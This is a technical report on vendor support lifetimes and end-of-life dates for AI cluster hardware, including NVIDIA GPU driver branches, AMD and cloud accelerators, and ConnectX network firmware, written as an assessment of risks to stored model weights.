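# Vendor support lifetimes and end-of-life components in AI hardware fleets

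## The parts of an AI cluster and what end of life means

An AI cluster is a group of computers on a fast shared network that work together to train or run one large model. Accelerators are the chips made to do the heavy arithmetic. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites a figure of about 92% for its share of the accelerator market. The cluster also contains disks, switches, network cards and server boards from many other makers. Nearly all of these parts run their own software, which each maker repairs for a limited period that it sets itself. An owner who keeps a cluster for many years can therefore end up with accelerators that still receive software repairs alongside other equipment that no longer does.

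Much of the security concern is about the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that encode what the model can do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled them out for protection because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research behind a model. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its structure, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. A *weight-bearing cluster* is one that stores or loads the weights of a valuable model.

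### The path of the weights

NVIDIA's reference design for large clusters, the DGX SuperPOD, is a useful guide to their parts. It is built from units of 64 servers, each with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes four networks in the design. One carries traffic between GPUs, and another connects to storage. The other two are for management. The "in-band" network is for everyday services and users, and the "out-of-band" network is for controlling the equipment.

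The weights start as files on solid-state disks in a storage system. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, certified partner companies make that system, not NVIDIA. The disks run *firmware*, which is software stored on a device that usually only the device's maker can fix. The storage company's software runs on top of the firmware.

The files pass from storage through a network switch. Switches also have firmware, and most run a network operating system on top of it. Owners depend a little less on the vendor here. According to NVIDIA, some of its switches can run an open-source Linux system. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee support for that system, but a capable owner could repair it without help. NVIDIA's simplest switches for InfiniBand, a fast type of network, have only firmware.

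A network adapter is the card that connects a server to the network. NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6*, a firmware release for the DGX B200 server, lists separate entries for the adapter that connects to other servers, the adapter that connects to storage, and a third card called BlueField-3.

Inside the server, the weights usually go into ordinary memory first and then to the GPU's memory. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes this as the traditional loading sequence, which handles the model's blocks of numbers one at a time. The weights reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's parts, which has its own switch chips and "retimers" that refresh the signal. Another piece of firmware, the BIOS, starts the machine. The July 2026 list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* shows that the firmware of a single server involves nine companies, including NVIDIA.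 Broadcom supplies the PCIe switches, Astera Labs the retimers, Intel the network ports, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia the disks, and Delta and LiteOn the power supplies.

The accelerator, at the end of the path, has firmware, as do the NVSwitch chips that connect the eight GPUs to one another. The accelerator also needs a driver, a program in the server's operating system that lets other software use the GPU. NVIDIA issues drivers in *driver branches*, which are numbered lines of releases. Each branch receives fixes for a set period, after which users must move to a newer one.

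Jain and colleagues explain that a server answering users' requests loads the model's weights into GPU memory at start-up and keeps them there for as long as the service runs. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte. The newer DGX B300 server has 2.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so one machine can hold a complete copy of a model that size.

Some weights take a more direct route. NVIDIA's *Magnum IO GPUDirect Storage* offers a path from storage to GPU memory that bypasses the server's memory. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, one set of GPUs trains the model while another runs it. The running copies need new weights after every training step. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a system that sends a trillion-weight model from 256 training GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account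 of its own models, describes a similar transfer that uses neither server memory nor remote storage. These transfers bypass some components, but they repeatedly send the full weights through the network adapters.

### Why a flaw in these parts matters

A security flaw is an error that lets someone make a device do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an adapter, a driver or a server's BIOS may take over a component that handles the weights directly or controls the machine holding them.

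Encryption gives only limited protection against an attacker who controls the firmware. NVIDIA's recent GPUs offer "confidential computing", which encrypts data travelling between server and GPU and blocks unauthorised programs from reading GPU memory. But the weights in that memory remain unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker who bypasses the access controls at the firmware level could read them. They also say that most services run without confidential computing, since it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20%. Their own defence scrambles the layout of weights in memory, but it isn't designed to stop an attacker who has taken over the server's operating system or firmware. They concede that such an attacker can defeat any software-only scheme of this kind. Defences above the firmware therefore depend on someone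 maintaining it.

One important part off the path is the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer on a server board that can control the server even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to manage machines remotely. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that BMC firmware is highly privileged and that an intruder could use it to disable security features, alter data on attached disks or spread malicious code through a network. In the SuperPOD design, the out-of-band network connects the BMCs with the management ports of the switches, storage and power equipment.

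A firmware flaw does not by itself amount to theft of the weights. The same design separates the out-of-band network from ordinary users, so an attacker would first have to get onto it. RAND points out that the size of the weights also makes copying them easier to notice. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and treats most of them as steps in a longer attack, and a flaw in an old switch would normally be one such step. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes state attackers using old devices this way to get into newer, supported systems. However, it concerns equipment that faces the public internet, and most parts of a cluster do not.

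### The stages of a product's end

"End of life" is an unreliable phrase. NVIDIA uses it for the whole process of winding a product down. In OpenEoX, a draft standard for publishing support dates in a form that computers can read, it means the single day on which all support stops. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, describe the standard as an answer to dates that are inconsistent, unreliable and often missing. Three narrower terms avoid the confusion:

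- *End of sale* is the last date on which a customer can order the product from its vendor.
- *End of security fixes* is the date after which the vendor no longer repairs newly found flaws, whatever other service continues.
- *End of service life* is the last day on which the vendor honours any support contract for the product.

OpenEoX has a separate milestone for each of these. NVIDIA's general definitions include only end of sale and end of service life, so a customer cannot tell from them when repairs stop.

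The gap between the dates can be wide. Cisco's *End-of-Life Policy*, from the large maker of network equipment, gives customers with a support contract three years of fixes for operating-system software after end of sale, and after the first year only "where available". Replacement parts and technical help for the hardware run for five. An invented switch, the Example 400, has the same spacing:

| Date | Milestone | What the vendor still offers afterwards |
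|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2020 | First sale | Everything |
| 30 June 2023 | End of sale | Fixes, spare parts, technical help |
| 30 June 2026 | End of security fixes | Spare parts, technical help |
| 30 June 2028 | End of service life | Nothing |

Suppose an owner buys one batch in June 2021 and another on the last day of sale, and runs each for six years. The older batch gets fixes for five of its six years. The newer batch gets them for three, then spends two years under a valid contract that no longer covers new flaws, and a final year with no support. This happens because the vendor counts support from the end of sale, regardless of when the owner bought the machines.

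People often confuse these dates with three unrelated periods. *Service life* is the number of years a machine stays in use, whether with its first owner or a later one. *Depreciation life* is the number of years over which a company spreads the machine's cost in its accounts. The *warranty period* is the time during which the vendor promises to replace hardware that breaks. NVIDIA gives its switches and adapters a one-year limited warranty when the customer has no support contract, but it is usually obliged to service a product for five years after end of sale. It also sells an extended warranty for adapters that "does not include software support", so an adapter can be under warranty while its owner has no right to help with its firmware.

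### Three states of weak support

A dropped product is one whose vendor has stopped repairing the device itself. CISA calls a device unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches for it. The owner can install the last available update, but if a flaw is found later, the owner can only replace the device, isolate it or accept the risk.

A vendor may still support a product but no longer fix the software version its owner runs. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* gives an ordinary production branch up to one year of fixes and a long-term branch three. Over six years of service, an owner who wants continuous fixes must change branches at least five times on ordinary branches, or at least once on long-term ones. Upgrading requires testing and downtime but no new hardware, and it works only while a current branch still supports the chip. After that, the product is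 effectively unsupported, even if the vendor hasn't formally dropped it.

This report calls a component *unsupported* if it no longer receives security fixes or runs a driver or firmware line that no longer receives them. Similarly, the US directive that accompanies CISA's fact sheet requires federal agencies to remove both hardware and software that the original manufacturer no longer supports, according to HSToday's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*.

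A *slowly supported* product is still entitled to fixes, but they come late, rarely or only on a best-effort basis. NVIDIA provides fixes for its long-term driver branches "on a reasonable effort basis". Fixes also take longer when many companies share code. RAND gives the example of PixieFail, a set of flaws in open-source start-up firmware that many vendors had built into their products. Each vendor had to issue its own fix, and the flaws became public before some vendors had done so.

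Slow support is hard to detect from outside the vendor. NVIDIA's firmware lists from February 2025 and July 2026 cover the same server model. The BMC, the BIOS and the NVSwitch chips all had newer firmware in the second list, while the Broadcom PCIe switches and the retimers on the motherboard side had the same versions in both. Version numbers alone don't show whether those parts had no known problems to fix or a fix was overdue.

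Failing to install an available fix is a different problem from running a product that the vendor no longer patches. RAND puts both under one heading, which makes sense when considering attackers, who can use either. But the difference matters a lot for replacement policy, because new equipment does not make a slow maintenance team install fixes faster. The work also takes time, about 80 minutes per DGX B200 server for the July 2026 firmware update, even when the parts update in parallel.

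### The question and the evidence

How much of the equipment in clusters that hold model weights is unsupported or gets fixes slowly, and should owners replace it sooner if AI makes exploits faster to write? The answer depends partly on two intervals. *Patch lag* is the time from a flaw's disclosure until the owner installs the fix. *Exploit lag* is the time from disclosure until an attacker has a working exploit. If patch lag is longer, the machine is exposed for the difference. A product the vendor no longer supports will get no fix, so it stays exposed until the owner removes it.

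Some invented figures show how differently a faster attacker affects each case:

| Equipment | Days until fix or removal | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, prompt fix | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| Slowly supported | 90 | 60 | 87 |
| Dropped, two years from removal | 730 | 700 | 727 |

The unsupported product is by far the worst in both columns, but faster exploits hardly change its position, while they move the promptly patched machine from safe to exposed. By this calculation alone, faster exploits are a stronger argument for quicker patching than for earlier replacement. But the table assumes that somebody writes an exploit in every case. If exploits become easier to write as well as faster, attackers may target obscure firmware that wasn't worth their time before, and old equipment would then lose the protection of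 obscurity, which support dates don't reflect. The calculation also leaves out flaws that attackers find before anyone discloses them. A support contract is little help against those until the vendor learns of them.

Vendor documents give support dates but don't show what owners have installed. Company accounts and operating records provide evidence of how long machines run, and fleet estimates and surveys provide evidence of how many have outlived their support. Case reports can show that attackers have used flaws in such equipment, but not how often, because they miss attacks that never become public. Many national security experts told RAND that this was true of the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of. Experiments with AI systems measure exploit lag. Rules and cost models cover the cost of acting on this evidence, including the cost of replacing a part that still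 works.

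## Vendor documents on accelerators and their drivers

Many security fixes for an accelerator come in its driver. A machine receives these fixes only while the vendor still writes drivers for the chip and the operator has installed a driver that the vendor still fixes. NVIDIA publishes end-of-support dates for its driver branches, but not for the A100 and H100 chips, which are used in many large clusters.

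### NVIDIA's driver branches

About once a quarter, NVIDIA starts a new feature branch for people who want to try the latest functions, and it does not update those drivers after release. About twice a year it starts a production branch, which gets quarterly fixes for up to a year. It designates some production branches for long-term support, which extends the fixes to three years on the "reasonable effort" terms already described. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, a guide for developers, says long-term branches start about 18 months apart. In its lifecycle document, NVIDIA formally commits only to at least one long-term branch for each generation of chips.

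NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives these end dates:

| Branch | Type | Fixes end |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 |

A higher branch number does not mean longer support, since R580 outlasts R595 by 15 months. Branches also drop out of the table quickly. NVIDIA was still updating R570 in January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026), but the table no longer lists it.

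NVIDIA still supports the H100, but it stopped fixing the R535 driver in June 2026. This report therefore counts an H100 server that still runs R535 as unsupported. Upgrading to R580 or R595 restores support. R580 came out in mid-2025, so operators had about a year to upgrade.

Operators who don't move to newer drivers remain exposed to known flaws. NVIDIA disclosed 14 in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, is a "use-after-free" error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker could use it to run code, gain higher privileges or steal data, but must first be able to run something on the machine. That condition is easy to meet on a server with many users. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, asked its members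 to first update shared machines and those that run outsiders' programs. It listed fixes for the R595, R580 and R535 driver branches. The first safe data-centre versions were 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, according to GCVE, a public database of flaws.

One operator then posted its inventory on NVIDIA's forum and asked whether it had to install the update. The post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, describes a financial company's site with no connection to outside networks. Comparing its driver versions with the fixed ones gives this picture:

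| GPUs | Driver | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 A100, 8 H100, 4 L40S | 580.173.02 | Fix installed |
| 3 L4 | 580.65.06 | Supported branch, fix not installed |
| 24 A100 | 535.261.03 | Fix not installed, branch ended June 2026 |
| 4 L40S | 535.129.03 | Fix not installed, branch ended June 2026 |
| 4 H100 | 575.57.08 | No fixed release listed, branch absent from NVIDIA's table |

Only 20 of the 55 GPUs had the fix, although NVIDIA still supports every type of chip on the list. Among the A100s, all in the same model of Dell server, eight were up to date and 24 were not. The operator had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell had referred it to NVIDIA. Each update also required an offline transfer and formal approval. The operator's question was fair, since isolation does make a flaw of this kind harder to reach. Newer accelerators would not have prevented this mixture of patched and unpatched GPUs,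 but one operator's request for help is not evidence of how common such mixtures are.

### The V100, from launch to last fix

The V100, part of the Volta generation of chips, is the best example of how support for an NVIDIA accelerator ends, because most of the dates are now known.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | NVIDIA launches the V100 |
| June 2020 to January 2022 | NVIDIA ships the last units, on dates that vary by version |
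| Mid-2025 | R580, the last driver branch for the V100, comes out alongside CUDA 13, which cannot build programs for it |
| November 2025 | NVIDIA AI Enterprise 8.0 comes out with V100 support |
| 2026 | PyTorch 2.11 omits the V100 from its builds for CUDA 12.8 and later |
| May 2026 | NVIDIA removes the V100 from AI Enterprise 8.1 and, retroactively, from 8.0 |
| June 2028 | Fixes for R580 end |

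CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing GPU programs, sits on top of the driver, and NVIDIA can drop support for a chip in one and keep it in the other. In 2025, V100 owners lost the ability to build programs for the chip with the newest toolkit. Programs built with CUDA 12.9 or earlier still run on it, with full driver support for as long as NVIDIA maintains the R580 driver branch.

The loss of Volta support then spread to PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for building and running AI models, which NVIDIA doesn't control. Its maintainers wanted to update cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of routines for neural networks, but the newer versions no longer worked on Volta. They explain in *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* that keeping the V100 would have blocked the update for everyone. They kept V100 support in a separate build, so V100 owners could still run that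 release of PyTorch, but only with the older CUDA 12.6.

The change to AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's commercial software bundle, was more abrupt. NVIDIA's *End of Life Notices* records that version 8.0 shipped with V100 support in November 2025. Six months later, NVIDIA removed that support from 8.1 and, retroactively, from 8.0. Customers who chose 8.0 partly for its V100 support now have to buy newer GPUs or use version 7, a long-term line that still supports the chip. Age does not fully explain the decision, because NVIDIA dropped five workstation cards at the same time, including one from the Ada generation, which is newer than the A100.

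Security fixes last longest, until June 2028, when the V100 will have had about eleven years of driver support. That is eight years after the last shipments of the earliest version to be withdrawn, and nearly six and a half years after those of the latest, based on the dates listed by NVIDIA (2026). Even a buyer who ran one of the final units for six years would have had driver fixes throughout. On this evidence, the driver is unlikely to be the first part of a V100 cluster to lose support.

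The end date also depends on which software the owner runs. For the V100, NVIDIA ends maintenance of its vGPU software, which divides a GPU among virtual machines, in July 2028. BGR's *Why Nvidia Discontinued Support For Some Of The Most Popular Graphics Cards* gives an end date of October 2028 for consumer cards of the same generations. The gap is wider for the older P100, whose vGPU maintenance ended in July 2026 although R580 covers it until mid-2028. NVIDIA's vGPU support also requires an active subscription, so it can end earlier if the subscription lapses.

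From 2025 to 2028, then, a V100 owner gets security fixes but less and less new software. The natural response is to stop upgrading, and NVIDIA itself advises developers who need the chip to "remain" on R580 and CUDA 12.9. That advice is sound if the operator keeps installing new releases within R580. One came out on 28 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and another on 15 June (NVIDIA, 2026). The danger is that operators who stay on the branch stop updating the driver altogether. The three L4s in the inventory above ran a supported branch and still lacked the fix.

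Freezing the layers above the driver is harder to do safely. NVIDIA promises to support R580 until 2028, but its guide gives no matching date for CUDA 12.9. An operator who wants identical software on every machine may also keep newer GPUs on older software to match the V100s.

The V100's loss of new software may matter little for valuable weights. A developer of leading models needs current software and would probably move its best models off the V100 long before 2028. The machines left on frozen software would then mostly do less sensitive work, such as running small internal services. This seems plausible, but no vendor document shows which models run on which chips.

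### The A100 and H100

NVIDIA's chip-by-chip list of vGPU dates omits the A100 and H100 because NVIDIA moved them from the vGPU product to AI Enterprise at vGPU version 16. AI Enterprise version 8 still supports both.

The list is still a guide to how NVIDIA sets such dates. Wherever it gives a last shipment date, "extended support" ends exactly three years later. Maintenance then continues until the last software branch covering the chip ends. Chips whose last branch is 16 all lost maintenance in July 2026, and those whose last branch is 19 will all lose it in July 2028, regardless of when NVIDIA stopped shipping them. Total support after last shipment therefore varies a lot. The P6 got just under five years, and one version of the V100 will get just over eight. The A40, from the same Ampere generation as the A100, last shipped in December 2024. Its extended support ends in December 2027,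 and NVIDIA has not yet set an end date for its maintenance.

The most direct statement about the A100 comes from a forum thread, *A100 80G End of Life*, in which a customer asked when support would end. An NVIDIA employee replied that software support typically lasts at least three years, and usually much longer, after the "last time buy" (roughly what this report calls end of sale). A colleague later confirmed that the answer still held. The three years match the extended-support column in the vGPU list, so the reply probably reflects real practice. But it commits NVIDIA to very little, because it describes only what is typical, gives no date for the last purchase, and refers customers to whoever sold them the system.

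An A100 bought on the last day of sale and run for six years would go without driver fixes for the last three if the vendor provided only the minimum three years of support. If the vendor followed its usual practice, as it did with the V100, the card would receive fixes for all six years.

The R580 driver branch runs on both the A100 and the H100, as the operator's inventory shows, and NVIDIA has published June 2028 as its end date. That is eight years after the A100's launch in 2020 and six after the H100's in 2022. NVIDIA has not announced a final branch for either chip, and PyTorch 2.11 includes both in its CUDA 13 build. Driver fixes for the A100 will therefore probably continue past 2028, but an owner planning that far ahead is relying on NVIDIA's past practice.

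Other forms of support can end sooner. NVIDIA's *GPU Expert Support Covered Products* (2025) lists hardware that a specialist support service will troubleshoot. The list starts with the server-module H100, excludes GPUs on ordinary plug-in cards and does not name the A100. These limits affect an owner with a faulty machine more than one waiting for a security fix.

### AMD's Instinct accelerators

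AMD's data-centre accelerators are called Instinct, and ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) covers four series, from the MI100 of 2020 to the current MI350. AMD's *System requirements* lists the older MI50 and MI25 as unsupported. Neither document gives an end date for any supported chip, so owners learn little about how long support will last.

The MI50 is the main precedent, and it is less reassuring than the V100. AMD announced in mid-2023 that full support would end with the next ROCm release. A developer quoted in TechPowerUp's *AMD "Vega" Architecture Gets No More ROCm Updates After Release 5.6* (2023) pointed out that the chip was barely five years old and still on sale. According to AMD's later release notes, reposted by Linux Compatible, bug fixes and critical security patches would continue only until the second quarter of 2024. Anyone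 who bought an MI50 at the time of the announcement could expect about a year of security patches, compared with more than six years for the last buyers of a V100. The MI50 may not predict what will happen to the MI300X, because AMD has kept the MI100 on its support list for longer and sells the MI300X to much larger customers.

AMD's approach to old software versions also differs from NVIDIA's. In the MI50 notes, AMD ruled out backporting bug fixes to older ROCm releases. In the *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), AMD replaces support for previous versions of Ubuntu and PyTorch with support for new ones. Operators have to keep upgrading to stay within what AMD has tested.

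In 2025, AMD separated the Instinct driver from ROCm. The current matrix lists twelve driver versions as compatible with a single ROCm release, so an operator can update the driver without rebuilding everything above it. When it made the change, AMD wrote that it "may" maintain a future driver series for longer with security fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD splits ROCm toolkit into two parts*. Unlike that possible series, NVIDIA's long-term branches have dates, though NVIDIA commits only to "reasonable effort" in supporting them.

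### Chips whose maker also runs them

Google designs accelerators called TPUs and rents them out through its cloud. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does the same with Trainium chips, and with Inferentia chips for running trained models. Customers never own these chips, so the makers have less reason to publish end-of-support dates.

Google appears not to publish end dates for its TPUs. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* announce several new generations and the end of support for old TensorFlow versions, but give no end date for any generation of chip between November 2018 and June 2026. They do suggest that support is long, since in March 2023 Google was still announcing new, experimental PyTorch functions for its second and third generations, and the third had been generally available since January 2019. End dates may exist in customer contracts or internal Google documents. Google does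 publish them for some hardware it buys, such as NVIDIA's T4 and P4, which Google Cloud has announced it will withdraw in August 2027.

AWS says more, though mostly about software. Its *Neuron Software Maintenance policy* (2026) covers Neuron, the software for both of AWS's chip families. AWS promises at least one month's public notice before it ends support for a piece of Neuron software. AWS does not apply fixes to earlier versions, so customers must install the latest release to get them. After support ends, old versions can still be downloaded but receive no security updates.

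These rules fit poorly with AWS's advice to owners of older workloads. One of its libraries for running models dropped support for first-generation Trainium and second-generation Inferentia in Neuron 2.29, and AWS advised users of those chips to stay on version 2.28. Under AWS's policy, users who follow this advice will not get fixes released for later versions. V100 owners face the same problem, but it is more severe here because the customer has a reason to freeze the software and the frozen version has no equivalent of R580's three years of support.

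AWS made an exception for first-generation Inferentia. It named driver 2.24 as the last version to support the chip and promised regular security patches for that version, without giving an end date. AWS had earlier announced 2.21 as the last version and later corrected this, so an operator that acted on the first announcement could have stayed on an older driver than necessary.

Neuron's policy doesn't cover the chips or the firmware underneath the customer's software. AWS and Google have an advantage over an owner of MI50s because they can repair their own firmware for as long as they choose, without waiting for an outside vendor. They also bear much of the damage if they neglect it. But outsiders have no published date to check them against, so a company that keeps its weights on rented TPUs or Trainium has to ask the operator directly.

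### Supported chips without timely fixes

An end date shows how long the vendor will accept responsibility for new flaws, but not how quickly it will fix them. NVIDIA refers to "reasonable effort" without giving a number of days, and AWS describes its maintenance updates as "as-needed".

On 28 April, NVIDIA released the R580 driver that fixed the May 2026 flaws, before it disclosed them. An operator that installed new R580 releases promptly could have had a patch lag of zero or less. The release notes don't give the date NVIDIA first learned of the flaws, which we would need to judge how quickly it fixed them.

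AMD's bulletins allow a better comparison because they list different chips with the same flaw. According to *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD released a driver update for the MI300X in May 2024 to stop data leaking between virtual machines through GPU memory. The fix for the older MI210, which also needed new firmware, is dated 9 June 2025. The MI210 was supported throughout those 13 months. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* gives the same dates for a second flaw, but the two flaws probably shared one repair, so they count as a single case of delay.

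AMD gives no public fix for the MI100 in either bulletin and asks customers to contact its engineers, an instruction it repeats in a February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026). Those customers may or may not receive a fix privately. The MI100 is still in the ROCm matrix, so a fleet inventory based on the matrix would record it as supported.

Newer chips have gaps in support too. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950 (GCVE-0-2024-21950)* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, describes a flaw in remote-management firmware that could let an attacker who already has high privileges read a limited area of memory. For the MI300X and MI300A, the entry lists "No fix planned" in place of a fixed version. AMD may have judged the flaw too minor to fix, which is defensible given the privileges an attacker would need. In the same month, AMD (2026) disclosed a much more serious flaw in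 its graphics and data-centre products, through which one virtual machine might read and alter another's data. Still, the MI300X is a current product, and its owners can expect to run it for years with a known flaw that AMD does not plan to fix.

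## Vendor documents on network adapters and switches

A V100 owner can get driver fixes until June 2028, but at least one network card from the same period lost support in September 2025. NVIDIA makes much of the network equipment in AI clusters as well as the GPUs. It acquired its network business by buying Mellanox in 2020, and its documents still use both names.

Most of this equipment runs InfiniBand, whose generations have three-letter names:

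| Generation | Speed of one link | Adapters | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | 100 gigabits per second | ConnectX-4, ConnectX-5 | Switch-IB 2 |
| HDR | 200 gigabits per second | ConnectX-6 | Quantum |
| NDR | 400 gigabits per second | ConnectX-7 | Quantum-2 |

EDR equipment dates from about the same years as the V100, and HDR equipment from about the same years as the A100.

### The five-year rule

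NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* comes closest to a general promise. Once NVIDIA announces a product's end of sale, its "typical service obligation" lasts five years "unless noted otherwise". The same guide defines a supported product as one whose bugs and security flaws NVIDIA will patch. Together, these passages imply five years of security fixes after end of sale. NVIDIA doesn't state this directly, so the best check is what it has released for older products.

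Under the paid support contracts described in NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), the company aims to respond to the most serious problems within an hour, but it makes no commitment about how it will resolve them and can decide to close a case. It doesn't have to renew a contract for a service it no longer offers. To reinstate a lapsed contract, a customer must pay for the missing period as well as any reinstatement fee.

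The contract also ends when the equipment passes to another party, so someone who buys a used cluster in its fourth year can't take over the first owner's contract, even if the five years have hardly begun. The buyer may still be able to install the firmware that NVIDIA posts on its download pages, but would have no right to receive help with it.

### How one ConnectX-4 card lost its firmware

In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released ConnectX-4 firmware with "security hardening enhancements" and recommended that owners install it. A customer later noticed that the download page had files for only five of the card's six InfiniBand variants, and that theirs, the MCX455A-ECAT, was missing. All the archived releases had included it, so the customer asked on NVIDIA's forum, in *Latest Firmware for ConnectX-4 MCX455A-ECAT?*, whether the omission was an oversight.

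It was not. The reply gave the variants' "end of life" dates and explained that service ends five years later:

| | MCX455A-ECAT | Other five variants |
|---|---|---|
| "End of life" date | 1 September 2020 | 28 February 2021 |
| Five years end | 1 September 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
| Firmware of September 2025 | No | Yes |

NVIDIA last updated its notes on the release on 18 September, so the card probably missed the new firmware by 17 days or less. NVIDIA was already preparing the same update for five closely related cards, and a sixth file would probably have taken little extra work, so it seems to have left this card out because of the support date.

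The timing also shows a problem with any fixed support period. NVIDIA had released earlier ConnectX-4 firmware in September 2024, according to its *Networking ConnectX Family Firmware Release Notes* (2024). When releases are that far apart, NVIDIA can learn of a flaw while a card is still supported and publish the fix after support has ended. The 2025 notes don't include descriptions of the weaknesses or the dates NVIDIA found them, so they don't show whether that happened here.

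The other five variants fared better, because NVIDIA (2026) released another ConnectX-4 update in February 2026, the last month of their five-year service period. Firmware updates for this family therefore continued almost to the end of the period, which the wording of the rule does not guarantee. The cut-off was also strict. A V100 server with an MCX455A-ECAT would have an unsupported adapter for almost three years while its GPU driver still received fixes.

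An owner could easily miss the change because the adapter keeps working and the release notes describe an update for "ConnectX-4 Adapter Cards" in general. This customer noticed it by counting the files on a download page.

### When the five years begin

The forum reply counts from the "end of life" date, but NVIDIA uses that phrase for a process with several dates. NVIDIA's *EOL notice for Mellanox ConnectX-5 VPI host channel adapters* (April 2022) covers eight ConnectX-5 adapters and a range of EDR switches, the largest with 648 ports. It gives the last dates for orders and shipments, but no date for the end of service.

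An adapter that left NVIDIA on the last shipping day would reach six years of service at the end of October 2029. Its support could end on any of three dates:

| Start of the five years | Support ends | Support for the last adapter shipped | Unsupported time in six years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 18 April 2022 | 18 April 2027 | Just under 3½ years | Just over 2½ years |
| Last orders, 30 April 2023 | 30 April 2028 | 4½ years | 1½ years |
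| Last shipments, 31 October 2023 | 31 October 2028 | 5 years | 1 year |

The five years most likely start on the last order date. NVIDIA's guide ties them to end of sale, which it defines as the last date to order a product through NVIDIA's "point-of-sale mechanisms". The 2022 notice defines its last order date in almost the same words.

The other readings are still possible. The guide's phrase "announced as" end of sale could mean that the support period starts with the announcement. A footnote to the notice seems to place end of life after last orders, which would suggest a later start. It also says that recovery work and upgrades between those two dates depend on what each customer negotiated before last orders closed. A large buyer should therefore get the end-of-service date in writing before placing a final order.

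Mellanox used to publish the date when service would end. Its *End of Life Announcement* (2011) set last orders for December 2011, last shipments for March 2012 and the end of service for November 2013. The last adapters shipped had only about 20 months of service left, much less than five years, but customers knew the end-of-service date before they ordered.

If the support period starts at the last-order date, any delay before shipment shortens the buyer's support. The delay was six months for ConnectX-5, and another NVIDIA notice allowed a full year, from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023. The last customer to receive the product in the second notice would get only four years of support. Time spent in a warehouse or waiting for a data centre to open shortens that further.

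Support for the ConnectX-5 adapters in this notice ends in April 2028, so one that entered service in January 2019 could have more than nine years of support. To get six full years, an adapter had to enter service by 30 April 2022, 12 days after NVIDIA's end-of-life announcement, so nearly everyone who bought one after the announcement got less.

The 2022 notice has a column headed "Last Supported Firmware Version" that can mislead owners. It lists version 16.32.1010 for the ConnectX-5 adapters, but NVIDIA (2026) released ConnectX-5 version 16.35.8008 in March 2026, nearly four years later. The column evidently does not identify the family's final firmware, although the ConnectX-4 case shows that a family release may leave out some variants.

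Outside databases can list an end-of-service date that is too early. One reseller's tracker, *Mellanox ConnectX-5 EN network interface card, 25GbE single-port SFP28*, gives 30 April 2022. An NVIDIA notice for certain ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 cards gives the same date for last shipments, so the tracker appears to have treated the end of shipments as the end of service. If service lasts five years from the last orders, in October 2021, it ends in October 2026, and an owner who relied on the tracker would have considered the card unsupported about four and a half years too early.

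### Long-term firmware lines

NVIDIA maintains some network firmware in long-term lines, much as it does with GPU drivers. These lines receive bug fixes and security patches for "up to three years". NVIDIA lists the starting month and later updates for two lines, but no end date for either.

The line that began in October 2023 had received six updates by January 2026. The first came one month after the line began, and the last came about seven months after the fifth. An owner on this line might wait half a year for a routine fix, even with full support. The line reached three years in October 2026, so its users can now expect to move to a newer line if one is available for their equipment.

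NVIDIA sometimes updates firmware for longer than three years. The ConnectX-5 firmware released in March 2026 is the eighth update to a line from 2022. However, "up to three years" is a maximum, and owners can't plan on an extension that NVIDIA hasn't promised.

A new version number is also poor evidence of a fix. NVIDIA states in its notes for two ConnectX-6 long-term releases, 20.43.2566 and 20.43.3608, that the firmware did not change and that it raised the version number only to match other ConnectX cards. The next release, in January 2026, fixed an error in how the card handled management messages (NVIDIA, 2026). An inventory tool that rates support by the date of the latest release would treat all three as equally good evidence of support.

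The middle part of the version number is more informative. In the October 2023 line it is 39 for every ConnectX adapter, and in the October 2025 line it is 47. A family whose middle number has stopped rising gets repairs to old firmware but no longer joins the new general releases. By mid-2026 the position was:

| Adapter family | Latest firmware | Date | Type of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-4 | 12.28.4706 | February 2026 | General |
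| ConnectX-5 | 16.35.8008 | March 2026 | Long-term, from 2022 |
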